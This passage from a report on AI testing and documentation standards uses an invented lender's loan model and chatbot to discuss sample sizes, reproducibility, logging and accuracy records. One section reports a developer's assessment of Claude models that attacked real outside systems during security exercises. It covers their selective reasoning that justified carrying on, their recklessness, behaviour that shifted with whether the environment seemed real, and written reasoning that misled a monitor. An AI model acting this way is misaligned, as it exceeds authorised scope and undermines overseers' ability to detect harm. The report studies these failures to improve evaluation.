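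| Leakage | Accuracy drops as soon as the model goes into use, or one suspicious field accounts for most of it |
| Repeated use of one test set | Scores keep rising on the old test but not on fresh applications |
| The best of many versions | The winner loses most of its lead in a second test |
| A tidied test set | The test has fewer applications than the lender received, and incomplete ones are missing |
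| An average across groups | Separate confusion matrices give different error rates |
| A fairness metric chosen after the test | No dated record of the choice exists, and other metrics fail |
| A group too small to judge | The margin of error is wider than the allowed difference |
| Outcomes known only for approved people | The report gives precision or a default rate but no recall |
| Stable but wrong decisions | A robustness proof comes without accuracy for the same applicants |
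| Changed circumstances | Recent applicants' incomes and debts no longer resemble those in the test |

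## Testing language models and AI agents

The loan model can only approve or refuse, and repayments eventually show whether an approval was right. The lender's assistant writes free text, which is harder to test. Suppose a refused applicant asks it, "Can I find out why?" On Monday it correctly explains how to request the reasons. On Tuesday, given the same wording and with no change to the software, it answers that the lender never gives reasons. This can happen because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and usually picks one partly at random. A tester who saw only the correct answer would pass the assistant without discovering that it can also mislead applicants.

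Correct answers are also hard to define. The applicant's question has hundreds of good replies, too many for the lender to list in advance, so a person, a classifier or another language model has to judge each one. A model's score can also depend on which of two methods testers use to obtain its answers. As Raza and colleagues explain, testers can compare the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, which produces the same result every time, or they can score text the model writes, in which case the result depends on settings such as the degree of randomness. Applicants see only written text, so the lender should test that and record the settings.

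The supplier may also update the model, and the old results would then apply to a version that applicants no longer use. Behaviour also depends on what the system is connected to. If the lender lets the assistant look up files and move appointments, it becomes an agent, a system that takes actions over several steps. The message "I have moved your appointment to Friday" may be true even though the assistant opened another applicant's file while moving it. Raza and colleagues therefore assess language models by their outputs but agents by the whole sequence of actions.

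### Reproducibility when outputs vary

A test method is normally called reproducible if a second laboratory that follows it gets the same result. Testers can come close to this with a language model by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions. But Bisconti and Galisai point out that these fixed conditions often don't match production, where loads vary and models change. They would define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". Two laboratories could then get different sentences from the assistant but still reproduce a result, such as how often it misleads people.

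The lender would first use a fixed version and seed to measure the share of conversations that contain a false statement about applicants' rights. It would then vary the wording of the questions, the load on the servers and the order of the documents the assistant searches, and measure how much the share changes. Bisconti and Galisai also want suppliers to declare which components behave randomly, provide an environment where outsiders can rerun the tests, and list the interactions that nobody has tested.

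Some disagreement between laboratories is unavoidable. If the assistant makes a false statement in exactly 1% of conversations, a test of 300 conversations will produce three failures on average, but about 97% of such tests will produce between zero and six. One laboratory can therefore find one failure and another find five without contradiction. If the second finds 15, the two have probably tested different things.

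This definition is a clear improvement, but as with robustness, two laboratories have to agree on the circumstances before they can compare results. As with the loan model, stability is not always desirable. ISO/IEC note in the 2025 draft of *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* that consistent behaviour can be undesirable when the environment changes. If a new law gives applicants a right to a human review, the assistant's answers should change that day.

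Repeating every test after every update can cost too much. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards separate what a company can monitor continuously, what it needs to test periodically, and which changes require a formal reassessment. The lender could decide that a new language model always requires a full retest but a spelling correction on a help page does not.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

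ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI. Only one of the four parts below has reached publication.

| Part | Subject | Type | Status, December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | TS | Published November 2025 | Requirements and guidance |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | TS | Second draft, registered for approval in February | Guidance |
| 7 | Red teaming | TS | In preparation | Guidance |
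| 8 | Assessing generative text systems | TS | In preparation | Requirements and guidance |

Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) applies the general software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers must follow the test processes in 29119-2 and produce the documentation in 29119-3, which includes test plans and status reports. They must also determine an appropriate treatment for each identified risk that testing can address. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they identify and record the relevant stakeholders.

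The lender chooses its tests according to risk. As under ISO/IEC 42001, it ranks its risks, such as the assistant misstating applicants' rights, and chooses a treatment for each, although "risk" here covers only negative events. The treatment may be a test, but the specification also mentions accepting the risk, transferring it or having a contingency plan. A lender could therefore identify the risk of misleading applicants and accept it without testing for it.

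If the lender does test, it can follow the sequence of levels described in part 2. Unit testing covers small pieces of code. Data quality testing and model testing, the two levels specific to AI, typically come next, followed by tests of how the components work together, of the complete system and of its acceptability to users. The lender has to leave the data tests for the language model to the model's supplier, but it can test the complete assistant with its own lending rules loaded. ISO/IEC call it "essential" to repeat model tests periodically in production, but the sentence does not use "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ISO standards.

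Part 3 has the same title as the draft that catalogues used to list as TS 17847, so it is almost certainly the same project under a new number. National bodies voted on it in the summer of 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second draft for approval on 6 February 2026. According to the 2025 draft, verification and validation analysis consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It complements testing but does not include it.

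Formal methods are of limited use for the assistant's answers. The tester has to specify the desired property precisely, and nobody has a precise specification of "does not mislead the applicant". According to the draft, verifying deep neural networks is also NP-hard, so it can become infeasible as networks get larger. The lender could more plausibly prove properties of the ordinary software around the model, for instance that no instruction from the assistant can change a credit file without an officer's approval.

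This part of the draft describes soundness and completeness inconsistently. It correctly defines a verification process as sound if a property holds whenever the process reports that it does, and complete if the process reports every property that holds. But just before these definitions, it describes soundness as identifying all valid behaviours and completeness as identifying all invalid ones, which is the wrong way round.

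The draft discusses simulation mainly for physical systems such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, but its reasons apply equally to an agent that handles appointments. Mistakes in a simulation hurt nobody, and testers can create situations that are rare in practice. The lender could build a copy of its systems with invented applicants and test the assistant there.

The draft refers to TS 25058 for evaluation and adds annexes on explainability, benchmarking and calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The draft defines the calibration measure as the ratio of confidence to accuracy. A single overall ratio can mislead, because overconfidence on questions about rights may cancel out underconfidence on questions about opening hours.

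### How many conversations to test

None of this gives the lender a sample size, but it can calculate one by the reasoning that gave 299 trials for the override. Suppose testers examine *n* conversations and find no false statement about an applicant's rights. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the lender can rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, so the highest rate it cannot rule out is:

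*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 conversations this gives 0.99%, and for 3,000 it gives 0.0998%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*. The lender needs about 300 conversations without a false statement to claim a failure rate below 1%, and ten times as many to claim one below 0.1%. If one of the 300 conversations contains a false statement, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the lender would need 473 conversations with only that one failure to bring it back to 1%.

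Even 0.1% may be too many. An assistant that has 20,000 conversations a month would still mislead up to 20 people.

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, so repeating questions is a poor way to enlarge a sample, though it is useful for studying variation. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each and the assistant always handles a given question in the same way, the 300 conversations give them only 30 independent results, and they can claim only a rate below 9.5%.

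The conversations also have to represent what applicants ask. Suppose one applicant in 100 is a victim of identity theft, and the assistant misinforms half of these applicants. These failures occur in 0.5% of all conversations, and a test of 300 random conversations has a 22% chance of including none of them. The lender should test this group separately.

The reviewers must also recognise false statements. If they miss half of them, finding none in 300 conversations supports a claim that fewer than 2% of conversations contain one, rather than 1%. A language model can review far more conversations than two loan officers, but the lender first has to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the law.

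Model updates make large samples hard to collect. The lender already checks 200 real conversations a month, so it would need 15 months to reach 3,000. If the supplier changes the model every three months, the lender can check only 600 conversations per version, too few to support a claim that the rate is below about 0.5%. To claim a lower rate, it would have to run a larger test at each release.

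### Users who try to make the assistant fail

Neither figure applies to a user who wants the assistant to fail, because a random sample measures how common failures are in ordinary conversations, and an attacker chooses what to type. If a phrase made the assistant promise a loan every time but turned up in only one ordinary conversation in a million, the lender would almost certainly not see it in 3,000 tests, yet anyone who knew the phrase could use it at will.

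Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from each failure and tell others what worked. A larger random sample of conversations doesn't solve this, because it still doesn't represent the ones attackers create.

Testers look for such failures by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system. Its scope, published by ISO/IEC, covers how to choose objectives and routes of attack, plan and carry out an assessment, and document and report the findings. The project has been on the committee's programme since April 2025, but no finished edition had appeared by December 2026.

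Part 8 is closer to what the lender needs because it covers systems that take text and produce text. According to its abstract, it will contain requirements as well as guidance. ISO/IEC report that a working group has prepared a draft. Singapore put the project forward for discussion at SC 42's plenary meeting in April 2026. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Enterprise Singapore described it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, though the committee has not yet finished it.

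In the proposal for part 8, ISO/IEC contrast red teaming with benchmarking, which scores a system against a target fixed in advance, but treat the two as complementary. The red teaming in part 8 would cover only attacks through prompts, not others such as corrupting the training data. The title of part 8 also excludes much of what agents do, such as moving an appointment, because these are actions rather than text.

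The proposal would not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This seems right for red teaming, because 50 attempts by a skilled tester can reveal more than 5,000 by a careless one. Hours spent, skills, methods and access to the system are therefore more useful to record. It is less convincing for benchmarking, where the number of prompts determines which claims the results can support. Part 8 could leave the number open and still require testers to report the highest failure rate that their sample cannot rule out.

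### Conduct that nobody had tested for

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Developers run these exercises before release to learn what a model can do. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The four incidents occurred in seven runs, most of which Anthropic has now studied closely.

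Anthropic identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. In "biased reasoning", models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. "Recklessness" was a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, but its audits before release did not reveal anything this severe.

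No ISO document discussed so far would have required a developer to name either behaviour as a property. The closest entries in ISO/IEC 25059 are robustness, which concerns correct results, and intervenability, which concerns whether an operator can stop the system. The draft second edition adds safety, and a developer could list recklessness under that heading, but only if the developer had already identified it as a concern.

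Part 2 comes closer to requiring a test. A developer that had seen milder forms of the behaviour, and listed them as a risk that testing could address, would have had to determine a treatment. It could have satisfied this with the kind of audit that Anthropic already ran, but those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. TS 25058 recommends stress tests with abnormal events, which is relevant but far more general than a test with this combination of conditions.

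Routine test procedures might have helped more. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a test plan that required someone to confirm the isolation before every run might have prevented them.

Part 2 requires test documentation, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to record a nonconformity and what it did about it. A developer whose own rules required isolated test systems would have had to treat the open connection as a nonconformity once it knew about it. However, an organisation can keep records and still miss an incident in them. Anthropic found one incident from January 2026 in August, after its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

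The records also needed careful interpretation. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later altered the evidence in the transcripts and reran the models from points within them, which is controlled variation in Bisconti and Galisai's sense. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when testers added signs that nobody had authorised it.

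A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the reasoning, and about 50% with access to only the actions, their results and the user's messages. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to record each tool an agent used, with the parameters and outputs. The incident is a good reason to keep that log separate from the agent's explanations.

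It also raises a problem for the simulations in part 3. Unlike a typical self-driving car's vision system, a language model may judge whether its environment is real, and its behaviour may depend on the answer. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

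### What developers publish and what the series offers

Anthropic's assessment names specific behaviours and reports how often they occurred, which the ISO series does not. In one recreated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Another simulation tested whether models would attack an outside platform. Eight production models never did, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%. The variant's result shows that the simulation can provoke an attack, which the production models' results alone could not show.

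The numbers still need the same scrutiny as the lender's. Anthropic measured biased reasoning by running each of 12 scenarios five times per model. Those 60 results are not independent of one another, and another developer's 12 scenarios might produce a different ranking of the models.

Random variation in evaluation results can hide a real problem. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks meant to teach the model appropriate limits and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably made the model more misaligned.

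Developers' evaluations lack a common procedure that an outsider can check. Each company chooses its scenarios, its graders and what to disclose. Anthropic has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when, and has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation of at least eight weeks. Both steps are voluntary, whereas a company that claims conformity with part 2 must follow the test processes and keep the documents even when the results are embarrassing, although it doesn't have to publish them.

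Raza and colleagues propose fixed safety rules that override average scores. Under one, a system that takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does elsewhere. Such a rule would make results easier to compare, but 20% is very lenient for an agent with access to people's loan files. The AI Security Institute (2026), in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, reports that an international network of public institutes completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice at a meeting in July. Members were still raising questions there about how to evaluate agents, so SC 42 has no settled method to copy.

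The lender can organise and document its tests according to part 2, and take the idea of an impossible task from Anthropic. For example, in a copy of the lender's systems, an invented applicant asks the assistant to waive a fee. The assistant has no permission to do this, but the testers have left the fee table unlocked. They count how often the assistant declines and passes the request to an officer, and how often it changes the table.

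## Documenting the system and its measured behaviour

The lender now has an accuracy figure for its loan model and several months of marked conversations from its assistant. A new head of credit risk, an auditor or a supervisor will not have seen the tests and has to rely on the lender's records. ISO and IEC have published a great deal on documentation, but most of it concerns which documents an organisation should have and which subjects they could cover, with much less on what makes a written result usable.

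### The documentation controls in ISO/IEC 42001

Four controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 deal directly with describing an AI system. The lender has to implement them only if its statement of applicability includes them. The right-hand column gives selected guidance from Annex B, as the Bureau of Indian Standards prints it.

| Control | What must exist | What the guidance suggests |
|---|---|---|
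| A.6.2.3 Design and development | Documentation of both, in line with the organisation's objectives, requirements and specification criteria | Type of model and learning algorithm, training plan, evaluation, security threats, how people interact with the system, a final description of the architecture |
| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | A decision on what each relevant group needs, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities, and delivery in an appropriate form | Intended purpose, instructions, assumptions about data, technical limits, test records, changes made in use, a plan for failures |
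| A.6.2.8 Event logs | A decision on when logging is on, which must include all the time the system is in use | Time of each use, the data the system worked on, outputs outside the intended range |
| A.8.2 Information for users | The "necessary information", provided to users | Purpose, notice that this is an AI system, how to override it, accuracy, harms to particular groups, updates, a contact |

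The middle column specifies little about what the documents must contain. A.6.2.8 requires the lender to decide when to log, but not what to log, and A.8.2 lets it decide which information is necessary. The life-cycle controls "leave many details undefined", according to the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides, *Implementation of 42001*. The guidance on both A.6.2.7 and A.8.2 mentions accuracy, but only in lists of what the documents "can" include. A lender could adopt all four controls and produce extensive documentation without recording how often its model is wrong.

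Some of the guidance uses the stronger "should". Documentation should be accurate and up to date, and the relevant management should approve it. The organisation should also document its criteria for deciding what to tell users. The last recommendation is the most useful to an outsider, because a lender that follows it but withholds the system's error rate from its loan officers has to record its reason for doing so.

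These controls do not guarantee applicants information about the loan model. Control A.8.2 covers what the lender tells users about a system, which includes applicants when they use the assistant. But loan officers are the users of the loan model, and applicants are only subject to its decisions, so for that model they are other interested parties. For such parties, control A.8.5 requires the lender to determine and document its obligations to report information. If no law or contract creates such an obligation, the lender can record that it has none.

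The crosswalk to NIST's US risk framework is consistent with this. The framework has one item on documenting test sets, metrics and tools, and another on documenting how far results hold beyond the conditions of development. The crosswalk matches both only with passages in Annex B, not with any of the clauses that every conforming organisation must meet.

### A list of what could be disclosed

ISO/IEC 12792 is a better guide to what to put in a document. It classifies the information people may need about an AI system in a four-level taxonomy. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025), which adopts the standard unchanged in Europe, describes transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to relevant stakeholders.

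| Level | Items include | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures | How applicants can complain; whether the model replaced loan officers |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, human factors, performance, comparison with alternatives | "Do not use for business loans" |
| Model | Algorithm, dependence on other models, training procedure, computing costs, functional correctness | The type of model and its measured accuracy |
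| Dataset | Provenance, properties, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Where the repayment records came from and who last corrected them |

The intended readers include supply-chain partners, customers, users, regulators and society at large. Customers want to know whether a system suits their situation, while auditors want to check it against requirements. The lender's supervisor may want the dataset level in full, and an applicant probably wants the first two levels on one page.

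The standard does not require anyone to disclose these items. CEN-CENELEC describe them as useful to consider "in at least some cases" and give reasons for omitting some. Source code may be proprietary, a contract may forbid naming a dataset's funder, and publishing what data labellers earned may invade their privacy. An organisation can also weigh the drawbacks of a disclosure against its benefits. The European edition's requirement that the standard "shall be given the status of a national standard" applies to national standards bodies and does not affect what a company must publish.

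Each of these exceptions is reasonable on its own, but together they let a company with poor results argue that the burden of disclosure outweighs its benefit. "Documented using ISO/IEC 12792" is therefore a weak claim unless the reader can see what the company left out. The lender could treat the taxonomy like the statement of applicability in ISO/IEC 42001, either filling in each item or marking it as omitted and giving the reason.

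The taxonomy is particularly helpful for the assistant because it is modular. A developer might document a general-purpose model at the model level and list its recommended uses at the system level. An organisation that builds the model into its own product can refer to the model-level documentation, write its own system-level documentation and discard the developer's list of uses where it is irrelevant. The lender would therefore refer to the supplier's description of the language model and write its own description of the assistant's purpose, which lending rules it searches and what it must not promise.

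The AI Standards Hub calls the standard a starting point and notes that it does not cover how society and the environment affect a system's performance. This omission is serious for a lender, whose results depend on the economy.

### Whether an explanation is true

Applicants refused by a lender usually want a reason more than a description of the system. OIML describes TS 6254, the ISO/IEC document on explanations, as covering approaches and methods for achieving explainability, but mentions no test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the factors it names drove the model's output. The lender should plan to check this itself.

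An explanation can be clear and still be unfaithful. Suppose a letter gives "short credit history" as the reason for a refusal. The applicant understands it, waits two years and applies again, but the refusal had been based on her postcode. Asking applicants whether they understood the letter would not reveal the mistake.

One check is to run the application again with a longer credit history and everything else unchanged. If the score hardly moves, the stated reason is suspect. The lender could do this for 200 letters. If 30 of them fail, about 15% of its explanations are doubtful, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The check can fail a genuine reason when two factors would each have been enough for a refusal, because changing either one alone may leave the decision as it was. Some altered applications are also impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history.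 The lender should therefore record how it changed the applications alongside the 15% figure.

The assistant adds a further risk because a language model can write a plausible reason for a refusal without having seen any of the loan software's output. The lender can give the assistant access to the reasons the software recorded, then compare them with the assistant's explanations in a sample of conversations.

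### What a system would log

A log is a running record of events in a system, and it preserves details that nobody would think to put in a report. ISO/IEC 24970 will be the standard on logging for AI. National bodies voted on the enquiry draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. ISO may have published it since, so readers should check the catalogue before citing it. Developers who built a log to the enquiry draft should check it against the later text.

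Under the ISO/IEC enquiry draft, the organisation has to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to record. Triggers for logging come from ordinary operation (such as a software error, an unusual input or a user's request), automated monitoring (which may detect an attack, unwanted bias or model drift) and human oversight.

An entry can include a timestamp, the source of the event, a code for its type, the data itself and a severity level. If an officer overrides a refusal at 16:42, the lender's log would show the time, the officer's screen as the source, the code "override" and the application number. A second entry would show either when the letter left or that the software withdrew it. The draft requires logging functions to make related events traceable to each other where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose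 and technically feasible. With the two entries linked, the lender could calculate how many real overrides took effect in time, which is better evidence than 200 trials.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, the log must record errors in more detail than other events, giving the error code, the severity and what happened next, including retries, fallbacks and whether anyone told the user.

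A wrongful refusal, the error that matters most to an applicant, will not trigger any of this. It fits the draft's definition of a software error well ("erroneous result produced by the use of software product"), but the software cannot detect it at the time because only later repayments can show that the refusal was wrong. To measure accuracy from the log, the lender must be able to match an entry with a repayment a year later, so it has to keep the entry at least that long. This may conflict with the privacy limits on storage, and VDE's summary recommends long-term storage only for logs that the law or a regulator requires. The lender should set the retention period before it starts and record the reason.

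The components listed for an entry also don't include the model version. A government standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends recording version information in audit logs and requires version management throughout development. The lender should also record the version, because if version 3.2 made the decisions in May and version 3.3 made those in June, a log without versions would mix the mistakes of both.

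The draft is stricter about documenting the logging itself. As applicable, the technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, the precision of timestamps and the limits on memory, and specify what the system does if the log fills up. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what is important changes over time. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard that refers to ISO/IEC 24970, has a subclause on continually reassessing which events to log. European providers have a particular reason to follow both drafts because Article 12 of the AI Act provides for automatic event logs in high-risk systems.

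### A record of the loan model's accuracy

A log contains millions of entries and a technical file may have hundreds of pages, so someone who wants to know how accurate the loan model is needs a one-page record. The invented example below covers the lender's test on 10,000 applicants.

The last column covers ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 4213. "Required" means the text uses "shall", though an Annex A requirement applies only if the lender has adopted the control. "Advised" means the text uses "should", and "possible" means either that Annex B uses "can" or that the item appears in the taxonomy. A lender that claims conformity with TS 42119-2 must also produce that specification's test documents.

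| Field | The lender's entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Loan model 3.2, in use since 3 February 2025; digital fingerprint of the model file attached | Possible: 12792, configuration management |
| Purpose | Approve or refuse consumer loans up to €20,000 | Possible: 42001, B.6.2.7 |
| Test data and origin | All 10,000 complete applications from the web form, March to June 2025; none used in training | Required for data used in AI systems: 42001, A.7.3. Advised for test data: TS 4213 |
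| Correct answers | "Repaid" means no payment over 90 days late in 12 months. Known for all 7,510 approved applicants and for a random 249 of the 2,490 the model refused | Advised: TS 4213 |
| Metric | Accuracy: correct decisions divided by all decisions | Method required: 42001, 9.1 |
| Result | 84.5% | Required: 42001, 9.1 |
| Uncertainty | ± 1.6 percentage points at 95% confidence | None |
| Results by group | Creditworthy applicants refused: group A 10% (8–12%), group B 20% (15–24%) | None, though Annex B mentions harms to particular groups |
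| Comparison | Approving everyone would be right for 78% | Possible: 12792, comparison with alternatives |
| Conditions of validity | Applicants aged 18 to 80; at most two blank fields; a fifth of applicants from group B | Possible: 42001, B.6.2.7. Advised towards customers: B.10.4 |
| Known limits | Applications are over a year old; no test during a recession; few applicants with short credit histories | Possible: 42001, B.6.2.7 |
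| Person responsible | Head of model validation, with name and telephone number | Required for AI roles in general: 42001, A.3.2 |
| Next test | August 2027, or earlier if the version changes, if over 5% of a month's applications fall outside the conditions, or if estimated accuracy drops below 82% | Date required: 42001, 9.1. Other triggers: none |
| Approval | Head of credit risk, 21 August 2026 | Advised: 42001, B.6.2.7 |

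The margin of 1.6 points is more than double the 0.7 that applies when the lender knows every outcome. It observed repayment for only a tenth of the refused applicants, and this adds a second source of error:

1.96 × √(0.845 × 0.155 / 10,000 + 0.249² × 0.9 × 0.631 × 0.369 / 249) ≈ 0.016

The first term under the root is the usual variation in who happens to apply. In the second, 0.249 is the share of applicants refused, 0.631 is the share of the 249 sampled people who defaulted, and 0.9 allows for the tenth of refused applicants whose outcomes the lender knows. The second term is about four times as large as the first, so lending to more of the people the model refuses would make the figure much more precise than testing more applications in total would.

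Without the field on correct answers, nobody could have noticed this. A reader would see 10,000 applicants, calculate 0.7 and trust the figure too much.

The fields with no basis in the standards are among the first a sceptical reader would check. A line such as "Accuracy, August 2026: 84.5%" would probably satisfy clause 9.1 as a record of the result, provided the lender had determined its methods and dates elsewhere. The full record takes perhaps a day longer to write, most of it spent finding information the lender should already have.

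A digital fingerprint, a term CEN-CENELEC define in the taxonomy, is a short sequence of bits that a program calculates from a file. It takes almost no effort to produce. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, whereas a version number changes only if someone remembers to update it. An auditor can therefore recalculate the fingerprint from the model in use and see at once whether the lender tested the same file.

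### Model cards and system cards

Developers had their own format for such records well before ISO/IEC 12792. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents to accompany trained models. Their free template includes the version, intended uses, metrics, evaluation data and caveats. It also includes the two measurement fields for which the lender could find no basis in ISO/IEC 42001 or TS 4213: how the developer estimated uncertainty, and results for separate groups and combinations of groups. The lender's record mainly adds a list of events that call for a new test.

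System cards are longer and cover more kinds of behaviour, such as the milder forms of recklessness that Anthropic has reported. A record of only one accuracy figure has no place for such a finding, because nobody defined a measure of recklessness beforehand. The lender should leave room in its own file for odd behaviour that testers happen to notice.

A system card, however, mainly reflects what the developer knew at release. Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents in a separate assessment, which someone who read only the cards would have missed. Developers also choose what goes into their cards. The lender chooses what to document too, but under ISO/IEC 42001 an auditor can at least compare its records with its plans.

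The lender can use the supplier's card to document the assistant at the model level of the taxonomy. The card cannot cover the lender's instructions, its lending rules or the questions its applicants ask. A low rate of false statements in the supplier's tests is a reason to choose that supplier, but it does not belong in the lender's record as a result for the assistant.

### How documentation fails

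Some documents describe a procedure but not its results. "The validation committee reviewed the fairness of loan model 3.2 under procedure 14 and approved it for use" may be true, dated and signed, and an auditor can check that the meeting took place. Yet no word of it would have to change if the model had done far worse, and a reader can use the same test to recognise other such sentences. Management standards make them easy to write because so many of the standards' requirements concern processes.

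Other documents give a result without its conditions. A lender's website can say "Our model is 84.5% accurate" for years, even though this may stop being true when the mix of applicants changes. A reader can test a document by picking a particular person, such as a self-employed woman of 83, and trying to find out whether the figure applies to people like her. With the full record, the reader can see in a few seconds that it does not.

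The most common failure may be that a good record is not updated when the system changes. If the record is for version 3.2 and recent log entries come from version 3.3, the result is out of date, however carefully the lender obtained it. Dates can also reveal this, if the latest update came after the last test. Annex B lists "revisions to claims about the system's benefits" among the information users can receive. A lender that replaces its model should withdraw the old figure the same day, even if it has no new one yet.

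Version numbers are less reliable for the assistant. The taxonomy uses the term "evolutive system" for AI whose behaviour can change without explicit action by its developer, for example because it stores information or uses feedback. A supplier may also update a model on its own computers without changing the name, and the lender has no file from which to calculate a fingerprint. The lender can ask for dated versions in the contract. It can also put the same 100 questions to the assistant every week and keep the answers. The answers vary anyway, so one different reply means little, but if the number of wrong answers rises from two to 15, something has changed.

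A reader with access to the lender's files can check for all of these problems by starting from one refused applicant, chosen at random. The log should show which version refused her and when, and that version should have a test record with a result and the test conditions. The reader can then check whether her application met those conditions. If the version number is missing, or the reader finds only a form marked "approved", the lender cannot show how reliable the model was when it refused her.

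## Dealing with values and effects on people

The lender can have complete, up-to-date files and still treat applicants unjustly. Three documents are meant to help with this. TR 24368 surveys ethical and societal concerns, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how a system affects people. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which began as an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard, sets out a process for building values into a design. All three leave the lender to decide which values matter most.

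### What TR 24368 contains

India has adopted TR 24368 unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023) contains the full text. According to its scope, the report is not intended to advocate any specific set of values. It warns that a system can have serious social consequences even when the technology works perfectly.

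The report describes three ethical frameworks. Virtue ethics specifies traits to pursue, such as honesty, and vices to avoid. Utilitarianism favours the choice that does the most good and the least harm to everyone involved. Deontology judges an action by duties or rules set in advance, without calculating the consequences.

These frameworks can conflict in the lender's case. Lowering the cut-off for group B would approve 140 more people who would repay and about 93 more who would default. A utilitarian would weigh the benefits to the 140 against the lender's losses and the harm to the 93 from debts they cannot pay. TR 24368 gives equality of opportunity as an example of a deontological rule. Under that rule, the lender may not keep refusing creditworthy people in group B twice as often as those in group A, even if the utilitarian calculation favours doing so. A virtue ethicist might ask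 whether an honest lender would keep quiet about the difference, but TR 24368 acknowledges that virtue ethics offers no specific guidelines for implementation.

TR 24368 gives no method for choosing between the frameworks, and its description of utilitarianism is unfavourable. It states that utilitarianism supports dissecting a healthy donor to give several patients new organs. Many utilitarians would reply that this would make people afraid to go to hospital, which would do far more harm.

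The report also defines fairness, which TR 24027 had left undefined. Under its definition, fair treatment respects established facts and societal norms and beliefs, and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. A note adds that fairness differs from the absence of bias. The definition is of limited use, because people who disagree about fairness usually disagree about which discrimination is unjust. Societal norms can also be unfair. If banks in a country customarily asked married women for their husbands' signatures, a lender that did the same would be respecting an unfair norm.

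TR 24368 takes a clearer position on human rights, which it describes as moral principles to which every human being is entitled. Its sources include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and conventions against racial discrimination and discrimination against women. It lists financial technology among the AI uses that can affect freedom from discrimination. Organisations can look for and reduce such effects, and people whose rights are affected can use grievance procedures that are clear, accessible, predictable and equitable.

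A commitment to human rights is a commitment to values, so it is hard to reconcile with advocating no specific values. It is still a reasonable choice for a document that has to work in many countries, although the rights are disputed. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) recall in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* that Singapore's delegation to a 1993 UN conference criticised the Universal Declaration as ethnocentric. They also discuss Ubuntu, an African ethic that gives relationships priority over the individual. They expect such differences to limit any standard that requires agreement on values.

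The report groups principles for AI under 14 themes, following the structure that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center used in its survey of 36 sets of principles. The themes include accountability, privacy, human control and professional responsibility. The report acknowledges that principles within one theme can contradict each other.

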